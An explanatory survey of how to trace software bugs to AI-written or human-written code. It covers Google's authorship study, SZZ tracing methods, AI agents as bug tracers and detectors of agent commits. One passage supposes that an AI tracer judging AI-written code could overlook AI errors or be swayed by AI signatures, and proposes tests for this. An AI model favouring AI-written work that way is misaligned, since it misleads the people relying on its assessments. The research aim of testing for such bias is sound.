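Google's tools record authorship at a finer level. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used those records to compare AI-generated and human-written C++ code in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*.

While a developer edits a file, Google's tools log which feature produced each changed byte, roughly one character of code. Tran and colleagues count autocompletion, code from a conversation, edits by agents and automated transformations as AI generation, and all other features as human authoring. Because code often changes again before submission, they then map these labels onto the lines and functions of the submitted version.

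For each line, they calculate a measure called AIShare:

AIShare = bytes from AI features / all bytes with informative authorship data

Suppose the agent wrote 30 of the 40 bytes in a line of the fee function and the developer changed the other 10. The line's AIShare is 0.75. If an automatic checker issues a warning about that line, three quarters of the warning counts toward the AI rate and one quarter toward the human rate. If a warning covers several lines, Tran and colleagues average the lines' AIShares, weighted by length. For example, if the warning also covers a 20-byte line that the developer typed herself, the average is (40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0) / 60 = 0.5.

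These fractions are a fair way to count thousands of warnings, but they don't identify the origin of any one of them. The fault may lie entirely in the developer's 10 bytes. Omissions are harder to attribute because missing code has no bytes to count. The agent's failure to exempt refunds would show up, if at all, as a warning on a nearby line.

The full sample contains 3.52 million submitted changes in many languages, from April 1, 2025 to April 1, 2026. The C++ part covers 10.46 million lines with usable authorship data. The AI share of submitted code across major languages rose from 29.0% in April 2025 to 68.6% in March 2026.

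The table gives rates for AI-generated C++ relative to human-written C++, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | AI relative to human |
|---|---|
| Warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 |
| Warnings about efficiency | 1.23 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Faults found by sanitizers, which look for errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs | about 1.3 |
| Reverts, in which someone undoes a submitted change | about 0.9 |
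| Review threads that block submission until the author resolves them | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Time until the change is merged | 1.19 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that automatic checks and human reviewers catch the fatal errors before or during deployment, and that the lasting drawbacks of AI-generated code are the maintenance it needs and the computing power it uses. Over the year, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by humans. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times.

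Warnings about needless copying of data and about how files include one another make up 82% of the excess warnings in AI-generated code. In a separate test on 50 functions, Tran and colleagues told the model which efficiency problems to avoid, and the average number of warnings per function fell from 1.26 to 1.12.

The results on errors don't show that the AI makes fewer of them. The figure of 0.94 comes from the final submitted code, after reviewers had raised nearly twice as many blocking threads on the AI's changes, so it measures only the warnings that remained after checking. Reverts count only the errors that someone noticed and repaired by undoing a whole change, so they would miss the refund bug, which a developer fixed with a guard.

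The review figures are not clear evidence against the AI either, because they are unadjusted and longer changes give reviewers more to object to. The median AI-generated change was 89 lines long, against 33 for human-written changes. The build failure and revert figures are also unadjusted. Tran and colleagues call the build failure rate "comparable" in their summary, which understates a figure of 1.3.

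The team also reports other limits. The study is observational, so developers may have given AI different or harder tasks. AI and human features sometimes touched the same bytes, so the team had to choose how to count them. The data don't identify the models, so the team can't tell whether older ones caused most of the problems. Developers probably also got better at prompting during the year. The results come from one company and one language.

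### Session transcripts

A byte log could show that an agent wrote a fee calculation, but not why the calculation ignored refunds. A transcript of the session might show why, because it would contain the developer's prompt and the list of files the agent opened. An investigator needs this kind of evidence to decide whether the error came from the request or from the agent.

Exarhakos and colleagues built EvoGraph, an add-on for code editors that saves each prompt together with a snapshot of the code. It arranges them as a branching graph, so a developer can trace a change back to the prompt that produced it. Twenty people tried it on programming tasks and found tracking the AI's changes easier and less mentally demanding than with an ordinary AI assistant. These findings are the participants' impressions and don't measure how quickly anyone can find the source of an error.

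Transcripts are also easy to lose. One developer interviewed by Exarhakos and colleagues complained that current tools clear the later history when someone returns a chat to an earlier state. A transcript of one session is also incomplete if the developer discusses the task with a second chatbot or changes the code by hand between prompts.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). These logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them at work, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise.

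The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't list a coding agent in an online shop as a high-risk use, so the shop doesn't have to log who wrote the fee function. Even for a high-risk system, the required logs cover how the system runs, not whether a person or an agent wrote its code. They are more useful for tracing errors in the system's decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 12 requires the log to include the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, so an investigator could see what the machine proposed and who confirmed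 it.

Six months would be enough for the refund bug, which surfaced in week 6, but it may be too short for an error that nobody notices for years.

### What logging costs

More detailed records reveal more about the people who made them. Transcripts can contain passwords, customers' details or a developer's clumsy first attempts. The replication package for Google's study leaves out records of individual people, which protects its developers but prevents outsiders from verifying the labels.

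A log that separates a developer's typing from an agent's also shows her employer how much of the work she did by hand. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a Cursor dashboard that shows teams and companies what share of their committed lines AI wrote. If managers reward or punish people for that share, developers have a reason to paste code in from elsewhere or to accept suggestions they don't need. The kernel contributors who kept quiet about AI use show that people withhold information when they expect it to count against them.

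Signatures take less storage than transcripts, which may include dozens of files that an agent read to change ten lines. Some tools avoid both central storage and central surveillance by keeping records on the developer's own machine. The open-source program agent-trace does this and lets developers share the records through Git notes, which are attached to commits. But if a developer replaces her laptop before sharing the records, the evidence is lost.

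Reviewers may also treat an authorship label as a check on the code, but the label doesn't show whether anyone tested the code or whether it is faulty. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, argues that kernel developers should care whether contributors understand their code, not which tools they used. His argument is a good reason not to accept or reject a patch because of its label, but a weaker reason to keep no record, because a contributor's understanding of the code today won't help someone find out two years later which model wrote it.

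## Tracing a bug back through a project's history

A project's history preserves the order of its changes even when nobody recorded who produced what. In 2005, Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published a method that uses this order to trace a bug from the commit that fixed it back to the commit that introduced it. Researchers call the method SZZ, after the three surnames. Many studies of how bugs arise rely on it, including comparisons of AI-written and human-written code. SZZ identifies a commit but does not determine whether a person or an AI system produced the faulty part of it.

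### The three steps

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, divide the method into three steps:

1. Find the fix commit. SZZ matches commits with reports in the project's bug tracker, for example through a report number in the commit message.
2. Trace the lines. SZZ lists the lines that the fix deleted or changed. For each one, it asks the version control system which earlier commit last touched that line. In Git, the command for this is `git blame`.
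3. Filter the candidates. SZZ normally discards commits that someone made after the bug was reported, since they can't have caused it. Whatever remains is the answer, which may be several commits.

The method assumes that the commit that caused a bug added lines that the fix later removes.

SZZ can make errors in its first step, identifying bug fixes. Lyu, Kang and colleagues cite a study by Herbold and colleagues in which half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes weren't, because people had filed other requests as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

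### SZZ on the refund bug

The agent wrote the fee calculation as a single line, and the developer added rounding inside it before the squash merge. The formatting bot later spread the calculation over several lines. The fix in week 6 added the two lines marked with a plus sign:

```
  def card_fee(amount):
+     if amount < 0:
+         return 0
      return max(
          round(amount * 0.02, 2),
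          0.30,
      )
```

SZZ finds this fix easily if its message mentions the customer's report. But the fix deleted no lines, so the second step has nothing to trace and SZZ returns no commit.

Fixes that only add lines are common. Lyu, Kang and colleagues found that they make up 17.47% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel, and an earlier study of Apache projects found a median of 7.64%. For *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial histories with known correct answers and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. In 14 of the histories that dealt with missing or deleted code, the fix only added code, and no configuration returned any commits for those 14.

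One remedy is to trace the lines around the addition, as a variant called A-SZZ does for the whole block of code that contains the new lines. In the refund bug, the formatting bot last changed the calculation's lines in week 3, so tracing them leads to the bot, which the but-for test had already ruled out as a cause.

The result also depends on how the second developer wrote the repair. If she had rewritten the calculation instead of adding a guard, SZZ would have had lines to trace and would have attributed the bug to the bot.

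### What each variant repairs

Researchers have spent two decades repairing mistakes of this kind. The table groups the main variants by the mistake each one addresses.

| Variant | Mistake in the original method | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SZZ (2006) | Names commits that only changed comments, blank lines or layout | Ignores those changes and follows the line further back |
| MA-SZZ (2017) | Names merges and other bookkeeping commits | Connects the line to the change before the merge |
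| RA-SZZ (2018) | Names refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does | Detects refactorings and leaves them out, but only in Java |
| L-SZZ (2014) | Names several commits when usually one is to blame | Keeps the candidate that changed the most lines |
| R-SZZ (2014) | Names several commits when usually one is to blame | Keeps the most recent candidate |
| V-SZZ (2022) | Stops at the last change, although security holes often date from early versions | Follows each line back to the earliest commit that changed it |
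| LLM4SZZ (2025) | Treats every deleted line as part of the bug | Has a language model pick the relevant lines and judge each candidate |

If the second developer had rewritten the calculation, AG-SZZ would have skipped the bot's commit and reached the right one, the squash merge of week 0. For the fix she actually made, the first six variants still return nothing, because they all start from deleted lines. LLM4SZZ might find the right commit, because its language model can also pick out suspicious statements in the code around the fix.

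### Precision, recall and reference answers

Researchers score a tracing method on two measures. Precision is the share of the commits it names that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct commits that it names. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a method returns both the bot's commit and the squash merge for the refund bug, and only the merge is correct. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

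To score a method, researchers need to know which commit introduced each bug. In early evaluations they usually decided this themselves, without having worked on the software. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, instead looked for bug fixes in which the developer had named the commit that introduced the bug. They found 1,930 by searching more than 19 million commits on GitHub.

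Since October 2013, Linux kernel developers have marked fixes with a line that begins with "Fixes:" and gives the ID of the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues collected 76,046 fixes with these tags, up to November 2022. They checked a sample of 383 by hand and judged that 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. In most of the rest, the tag pointed to something related, such as an incomplete earlier fix, or they didn't know the kernel well enough to decide.

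Lyu, Kang and colleagues ran the original SZZ and five variants on the whole Linux dataset. The original method had a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.49. R-SZZ did best, with an F1 of 0.51. It returns only one commit per fix, which raised its precision to 0.59 but lowered its recall to 0.45.

Methods with similar scores can also behave very differently. In the experiment by Higo and colleagues, a popular tool called PyDriller solved 161 of the 279 histories. A rule that always named the second commit solved 160, but only 97 histories were solved by both. Artificial histories can show the situations in which a tool fails, but not how often it is right in real projects.

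### Where the missing causes are

Lyu, Kang and colleagues also sorted every Linux fix by what happened when they ran the original SZZ on it.

| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| SZZ found every cause | 57.7% |
| SZZ found some of the causes | 1.3% |
| The fix only added lines | 17.5% |
| The cause only deleted lines | 0.5% |
| The cause was further back in the history of the same lines | 4.1% |
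| The cause was elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
| The cause was elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
| The cause was in another file | 7.2% |

The last row leaves out fixes that only added lines. Over the whole dataset, more than 13% of the bug-introducing commits have no file in common with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used, so each of those files needed a unit conversion. The developer forgot one file, and the fix later added the conversion there. The forgotten file's history doesn't show the mistake, because the mistake was not changing that file.

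The same could easily happen when an agent changes a shared setting without checking every place that uses it. Line tracing would then either find nothing or point to whoever wrote the file the agent left unchanged, possibly a person who did nothing wrong.

### Agents as tracers

To find where a bug came from, a programmer runs `git blame`, then reads commit messages, searches for names and looks at old versions of the code. In 2026, several groups gave this job to AI agents. The table shows the F1 scores they report.

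| Study | Test cases | Original SZZ | LLM4SZZ | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risse and Böhme | 200 Linux fixes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Lyu, Shi and colleagues | 1,500 Linux fixes | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Kondo and colleagues | 79 Java fixes | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the cases and the calculations differ. Risse and Böhme calculate precision and recall for each fix and then average them, while the other two teams pool all the commits before calculating either.

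Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, first had an agent judge the candidate commits that SZZ produced. If none convinced it, the agent did a binary search through the history of the changed files, checking at each step whether the bug was already there. They then found that the agent did at least as well without the binary search, at about half the cost.

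Their simpler version gives the agent the fix, its message and every commit that ever changed the files in the fix, sometimes more than 1,000. The agent takes short strings from the fix or its message, searches the commits for them and reads the matches. This also works when the fix only adds lines. In one kernel fix that added a check for a missing value, the agent searched for the name of the function involved and found the commit that had introduced it.

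For the refund bug, an agent would probably search for `card_fee`, find the squash merge and the bot's reformatting, read both and choose the merge.

The improvement doesn't come only from better language models, because LLM4SZZ scored between 0.61 and 0.65 with each of three models. It also doesn't seem to come from the model having seen the answers in training, because the simple agent scored 0.82 on 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended.

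The figure of 0.81 may still be slightly too high. The agent is given only the history of files that the fix changed, so it can't find a cause in any other file. The cause was in another file for 11 of the 200 fixes in the sample (5.5%), compared with more than 13% of causes in the full Linux dataset. The agent scored 0.86 on the other 189 fixes, so if 13% of the sample had had causes in other files, its overall score would have been about 0.75.

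*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentSZZ, whose agent can look in any file and has five search tools and at most 15 steps. The agent normally starts with `git blame`. If the fix only adds lines, its instructions suggest tracing the surrounding lines first and then searching the history for relevant names. If several candidate commits remain, it applies the but-for test to each, checking whether the bug would exist without that commit.

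Among Linux bugs whose fixes only add lines, AgentSZZ found 64% of the causes, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ. When the cause was outside the history of the files in the fix, AgentSZZ found only 43%, though LLM4SZZ found 16%. In one case, AgentSZZ started from a storage driver fix and took ten steps to reach a rewrite of a shared library from four years earlier.

The agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Lyu, Shi and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and found that the agent had given 40 of them with high confidence. In 24 of the 50, it had chosen a plausible nearby commit instead of going back to the earliest faulty one.

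Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave an agent the most freedom. Claude Code received a copy of each project's history, the fix, and a short request to find the commit that introduced the bug. The researchers ran each of the 79 cases three times. In about 80% of the runs, the agent first looked through the history and then opened individual commits. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`.

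With the same language model, Claude Code scored 0.771, Risse and Böhme's simple agent 0.696 and AgentSZZ 0.685. But not every agent with a command line does well. When Lyu, Shi and colleagues gave a general-purpose agent a command line and a smaller model, its F1 was below 0.3 on every dataset.

Kondo and colleagues also hid the answers more carefully. All 79 fix messages contained the ID of the bug-introducing commit, and 32 gave other clues, such as a description of the change that caused the bug. They removed the IDs and the other clues. The earlier agent studies mainly removed the IDs, so some of their success may have come from clues that an investigator wouldn't normally have.

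### Which commit introduced the bug?

Claude Code's answer differed from the reference answer at least once in 22 of the 79 cases. Kondo and colleagues examined these cases and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six and the reference answer in seven. In one of the seven, the bug was in an app's Android code, but the developer had named a commit that changed only the iOS code.

The remaining nine cases had no single right answer. In four, one commit introduced the flaw and a later one triggered it. Two depended on whether a performance problem or a warning from an automatic checker counts as a bug. In another two, the same change existed under different IDs on different branches. In the last, the fix repaired two bugs, but the reference answer covered only one.

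Kondo and colleagues then corrected four of the wrong reference answers and dropped the other three cases along with the nine ambiguous ones. On the remaining 67 cases, the same answers from Claude Code scored 0.938.

That score covers bugs with one clear cause. It probably also overstates Claude Code's performance, because Kondo and colleagues fully investigated only the cases where it disagreed with the reference answer. Where it agreed, they checked that the commit was plausible but didn't look for others. The score of Risse and Böhme's simple agent also rose, from 0.696 to 0.826.

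The 16 faulty or ambiguous reference answers are 20% of the original 79. Lyu, Kang and colleagues checked the Linux tags by hand and found that 19% did not clearly point to the cause. A gap of a few points between two tracers that both score around 0.8 could easily come from problems in the reference answers.

The difference between introducing and triggering a bug matters most when deciding whether the bug came from a person or an AI. Suppose the shop handled refunds in separate code until week 5, when a developer sent them through the agent's fee function. The flaw would have been in the function since week 0, but no customer could have run into it before week 5. The three sets of rules below lead to three different answers.

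| Rule | Bug-introducing commit | Who produced the change |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSZZ's instructions: a commit that only triggers an existing bug doesn't count | Week 0 | The agent |
| A test that first fails at the commit | Week 5 | The developer |
| SZZBench's rule: every commit that the failure depends on counts | Both | Both |

Kondo and colleagues ran the second kind of test in their four cases. Each time, the test passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. The developers who wrote the reference answers sometimes named the earlier commit and sometimes the later one.

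One could also argue that the agent's function was correct in week 0, because nothing in the shop sent it a negative amount. Researchers who count bugs by origin therefore need to choose their rule for assigning origin before they look at who wrote which commit.

### When agents write the code

Almost all the evidence on accuracy comes from code that people wrote before coding agents were common. Rosa and colleagues published their dataset in 2021, and the main Linux dataset ends in November 2022. Risse and Böhme used 100 newer Linux fixes, which may involve some AI-written code, but they didn't analyze that code separately. So it isn't known whether the scores carry over to agent-written code, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

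AI-generated changes were typically much longer than human-written ones in Google's C++ data. L-SZZ picks the largest candidate commit, so it will choose a long AI commit over a short human one even if the human one caused the bug. R-SZZ picks the most recent candidate, so it tends to blame the person when people polish agents' drafts, and the agent when agents tidy up people's code. Counts of AI and human bugs that use either variant will share its bias.

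A trace that ends at a very large commit is also less useful. If an agent adds a whole feature in one commit, the trace gives the date of the error but doesn't narrow down the cause much. If an agent fixes a bug and cleans up the surrounding code in the same commit, SZZ also traces the lines that the cleanup deleted and may name commits unrelated to the bug.

At best, the refund bug can be traced to the squash merge of week 0, which combines the agent's draft with the developer's edit.

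Even if the two commits had been kept separate, `git blame` would have named the developer's commit for the 30-cent minimum that caused the error. She added her rounding to the line that the agent had written, and `git blame` names only the last commit to change a line. In one of Higo and colleagues' artificial histories, two commits likewise each wrote part of a faulty condition on one line, and tracing by line found only the second.

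Tracing each word and symbol found both. This method solved 11 of the 46 hardest histories, all of which involve more than one responsible commit, and no other configuration solved more than four. But it returned nothing for 63 of the 279 histories, compared with 18 for the equivalent line-based method. A fix that only inserts a symbol changes a line but deletes no symbols, so the word-and-symbol method has nothing to trace.

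**Agents rewriting agents' code.** `git blame` stops at the last commit that changed a line. If a second agent reorganizes the fee function without changing its behavior, `git blame` points to the second agent's commit, although the first agent introduced the error. RA-SZZ is meant to skip such rewrites, but it works only in Java. An agent that reads the code can skip them in any language, but not reliably. In 11 of the 50 errors that Lyu, Shi and colleagues examined, AgentSZZ stopped at a later related commit, such as a refactoring or a follow-up change.

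The second agent might also discard the function and write a new one from the same incomplete request. If it independently makes the same mistake, the error has entered the project twice, and the later commit introduced the one that customers encounter. The two kinds of rewrite can look very similar in the history, but a transcript of the second agent's session might show which one happened.

If the developer opened the pull request and merged it herself, the squashed commit probably carries her name. Even a perfect tracer would then return a commit in her name, although the agent wrote most of the function.

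### When an AI judges AI-written code

An agent that traces bugs in AI-written code may be judging its own work or that of a similar model. The three 2026 studies of agents as tracers don't separate AI-written from human-written code, so they can't show whether a tracer is more likely to overlook an AI's mistakes or to blame an AI for a person's mistakes.

One reason to check is that a model that overlooked refunds when it wrote the function may overlook them again when it looks for the cause of a bug. Another is that tracers use their own definitions of a bug. In the two cases about performance problems and checker warnings, Claude Code sometimes answered that no commit had introduced a bug. AI-generated code drew more efficiency warnings than human-written code in Google's data, so a tracer that doesn't count such problems as bugs would make AI-generated code look better than it is.

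Signatures could also influence the tracer. Claude Code uses commit messages to decide which commits to open, and some of those messages name an AI co-author.

A test would need histories in which the experimenters know who wrote each part. They could build these histories with the kind of generator that Higo and colleagues use, plant the same errors in agents' and people's commits, and compare how often tracers from different companies find the errors in each group. They could then swap the signatures on the commits and see whether the tracers' answers change.

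Until someone does this, researchers who use an agent to trace bugs can at least hide the signatures from it. Kondo and colleagues repeated their experiment with every commit message removed. F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.751, which was not statistically significant, although the runs took 26% longer. Researchers hiding signatures would also have to remove the commits' author names.

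## Detecting AI-written work when no record was kept

A trace through the shop's history ends at the squash merge of week 0. If nobody signed that commit or kept a log, an investigator has only its message, size and code. A detector is a program that uses such evidence to estimate whether an AI wrote something.

### What detectors look at

The simplest evidence is size. Coding agents tend to write long commit messages and make large changes, so a detector can do fairly well by counting words and lines. Other detectors measure code style, such as indentation, naming and the number of comments.

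Some detectors use word statistics. A common method, TF-IDF, gives each word in a commit a weight that rises with how often the commit uses it and falls with how many other commits do. A classifier then learns which words agents favor. Other detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, on the theory that AI writing is more predictable than human writing. A detector can also ask a language model to judge whether a person or an AI wrote the commit.

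### The test on 7.8 million commits

Horikawa and colleagues tried most of these methods on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub projects, made in three 15-month periods between 2020 and August 2026. They identified the commits of five agents by their signatures, removed known bots and labeled the rest human. They then deleted the signatures, tool links and vendor templates, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They tested the detectors on commits made since June 2025, from projects that weren't in the training data.

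The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen agent commit than to a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Precision is the share of flagged commits that agents wrote, and recall is the share of all agent commits that the detector flags.

| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall |
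|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) on 32 measures of message, size and style | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF on message and code | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF on message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF on code only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |
| GPT-6 Sol as judge, shown 16 labeled examples | 0.802 | 0.143 | 0.792 |

The judge was tested on only a sample of 4,000 commits, half of them by agents, and its precision at the agents' real share of 5.9% is an estimate. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.783 on the same sample, so the judge did about as well without special training.

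Most of the signal comes from the commit message. Adding the code to the message didn't raise TF-IDF's AUC, and a detector that used only the number of words in the message, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789. Within the same project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543.

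In the refund bug case, the commit would have looked much more human to these detectors if the developer had replaced the squash merge's message with one short line, even though the fee calculation would have been the same.

### How a high AUC can go with low precision

Precision, unlike AUC, depends on how common agent commits are. If agents wrote 590 of 10,000 commits, the best detector in the table would find about half of them, or 293. At its precision of 0.332, it would also wrongly flag about 590 human commits. That is only 6.3% of the 9,410 commits people wrote, but about twice the number of agent commits it found.

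The general formula is:

precision = (share × recall) / (share × recall + (1 − share) × false-flag rate)

Share is the fraction of commits that agents wrote, and the false-flag rate is the fraction of human commits that the detector flags. In the next table, the recall stays at 0.497 and the false-flag rate at 6.3%, and only the share changes.

| Commits written by agents | Chance that a flagged commit is an agent's | Chance that an unflagged commit is an agent's |
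|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 33% | 3% |
| 20% | 66% | 12% |
| 50% | 89% | 35% |
| 80% | 97% | 68% |

In a project where agents are rare, a detector's flag is weak evidence that an agent wrote the code. A team that delegates most of its coding to agents could trust the flags but would learn almost nothing from a commit without one.

Horikawa and colleagues observed the same effect with a detector they trained on commits from June 2025 and left unchanged. As Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, the detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320, without a matching improvement in AUC.

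Some summary scores can hide a detector's failure to identify agent commits. Weighted F1, for example, averages the F1 scores for agent and human commits according to how many there are of each. The best detector scores 0.919 on this measure, while a program that labeled every commit human would score 0.912.

### New agents and later months

A detector will also be used on work by agents that didn't exist when it was trained. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by leaving one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every project in which it appeared. With Claude Code left out, TF-IDF's AUC on its commits was 0.524, barely better than guessing. XGBoost did better, at 0.702, because message length carries over between agents more easily than vocabulary does. But with the cutoff that worked best for the known agents, XGBoost flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

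Performance also changes over time. The AUC of the detector trained on June 2025 data fell from 0.83 to 0.61 for Copilot between July 2025 and May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August, with no retraining. One likely reason is that Copilot's messages changed. The share with a line reading "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later recovered.

Human commit messages have also become longer since 2020, and the detectors were worse at distinguishing agents' commits from recent human commits than from those of 2023 and 2024. If an investigator applied an old detector to this year's commits, a rise in flags could come from more agent commits, longer human messages or a new message template.

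### Telling agents apart from each other

Some reported figures for detecting agents are much higher. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reports an F1 of 97.2% on 33,580 pull requests. But the task was to identify which of five known agents had submitted each request, and the data included no human-written requests. Because the classifier must name one of the five agents, it would attribute any person's work to an agent.

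The 97.2% is also weighted by the number of requests, and OpenAI's Codex submitted 64.9% of them. The simple average of the five agents' F1 scores is 0.89. The classifier found 57% of Claude Code's requests, of which there were only 458.

The study's strongest clue was how many commit messages ran over several lines. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), showed that signatures cause much of that pattern, because a signature takes up its own line. Removing signatures and similar markers cut Copilot's share of multi-line commits from 55% to 2%. Agents were still easy to tell apart overall, with a weighted F1 of 0.957, but the F1 for Claude Code was only 0.56.

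*AgenTag* also tests how well pull requests by agents can be distinguished from those by people, using equal numbers of each. The F1 was 0.89 with all the evidence, 0.85 with only the title and description, and 0.65 with only the code. In a stricter test on unseen projects that had both kinds of pull request, the title and description gave an F1 of 0.81.

These results are closer to the commit study's than they look. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 89% of agents' requests and 89% of people's. If agents wrote 5.9% of all requests, only 34% of those flagged as agent-written would be theirs.

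Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections, because both studies count an AI-written request as human if it has no signature. In AIDev, 5.0% of the human-labeled requests openly mention an AI tool. Ghaleb found that this share was 39.1% among the 87 human-labeled requests that his detector scored as most likely to be an agent's, although the detector's input excluded those mentions. The true precision of such detectors may therefore be higher than measured, but nobody knows by how much. Wrong labels also distort any error rates that researchers calculate from them.

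### Finding the AI's lines in a mixed file

Finding the origin of the refund bug requires knowing who wrote a single line rather than who made a commit. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) provides a test for this, built from 4,196 Python files that people had written before 2020. A language model chose passages in a file, replaced each with a comment describing the code's purpose, and then wrote new code from the comments. Repeating this with three models produced 10,488 mixed files with 2.8 million lines, 17% of them AI-written. The researchers left about a tenth of the files unchanged so that detectors couldn't rely on every file containing AI code.

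The better of two existing detectors had a top F1 of 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for chunks, which are runs of consecutive lines by the same author. Even these scores probably make it look better than it is. The chunk F1 is lower than both the reported precision (0.54) and recall (0.56), which is impossible for a single class, so the scores are probably averages over the human and AI classes. Pure guessing gets a recall of 0.5 on such an average. The other detector labeled almost everything as AI-written.

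A newer detector does somewhat better. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files, then scored each piece of code by which copy predicted it better. After they added a component that scores whole lines, their system reached an F1 of 0.625 on the *HybridCodeAuthorship* files. But its AUC for lines was only 0.589, and they describe every method they tried as near chance at that level. The two papers may not calculate F1 the same way, so the AUC is probably the safer measure.

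Xu and colleagues also show why AI code is hard to detect in files that mix it with human code. Their basic score had an AUC of 0.964 when an AI had written a whole file from a description, but 0.601 when it had only filled gaps in a human's file. A short AI passage contributes little to a file's overall score, and the typical AI passage in the *HybridCodeAuthorship* files is two lines long. The AI also copies the names and layout of the code around it, so the passage itself looks more human.

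False alarms are a serious problem when classifying individual lines. On 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, which Xu and colleagues treat as human-written, the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of files but 17.3% of lines. At that rate, it would mark about 35 lines of a 200-line human-written file as AI-written.

### Edited prose

Detecting AI edits in ordinary text currently works better than finding AI lines in code. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) matched human texts with AI-edited versions, marked which words the AI had changed or added, and trained a detector to find those words without seeing the original. The detector had an AUC of 0.885 for single words, and it sorted whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with an average F1 of 0.916.

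The word-level figure pools the words of many texts, so it partly reflects how well the detector identifies texts that an AI edited heavily. Bao and colleagues also tested how well it ranked the edited words within each text. Average precision, which combines precision and recall over all cutoffs, was 0.679 within texts and 0.835 for the pooled words. Light corrections barely changed the detector's scores.

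This method cannot detect deletions, because they leave no words to mark. If an AI tidied the shop's request and dropped a sentence saying that refunds carry no fee, the method could flag the sentences the AI reworded but not the omission that caused the bug.

Drafts that mix human and AI writing can also be harder to classify than purely human or heavily AI-edited ones. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) reports this from tests on documents that went from human-written to AI-edited over nine successive versions.

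### Choosing what to inspect

A detector's score can help an investigator decide where to look first. Horikawa and colleagues found that agents had written 31.6% of the 1% of commits with the highest XGBoost scores, about five times their share of all commits. An investigator with time to check only 100 commits out of 10,000 could therefore start with the highest-scoring ones, although those 100 would include only about 5% of the agents' commits.

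For the refund bug, a high score would be a good reason to ask the developer which tools she used and whether she still has the session transcript, but it wouldn't show that the AI made the error. The score covers the whole squash merge, including the developer's rounding, and it depends mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. Large changes also have more places for mistakes, so the detector will probably flag a larger share of buggy commits than of commits in general, whoever wrote them.

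Ghaleb says that his results on unfamiliar agents support "triage rather than adjudication". The same limit applies to familiar agents, because even if the shop were certain that the agent wrote the fee function, that wouldn't settle what caused the bug.

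## How wrong authorship labels distort error rates

Researchers who compare the error rates of AI-written and human-written work usually sort the work by signatures, detectors or the account that submitted it, and all of these put some work in the wrong group. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people using records that are sometimes wrong. They call it misclassification of exposure, and their methods apply here if "exposed" means "written by an AI".

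Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its software in a year, and AI agents write 4,000 of them.

| True author | Faulty | Sound | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 240 | 3,760 | 4,000 | 6% |
| People | 180 | 5,820 | 6,000 | 3% |

The AI's true error rate is 2.0 times people's, a difference of 3 percentage points. A researcher who sees only the authorship labels may estimate a very different gap.

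### Signatures lost at random

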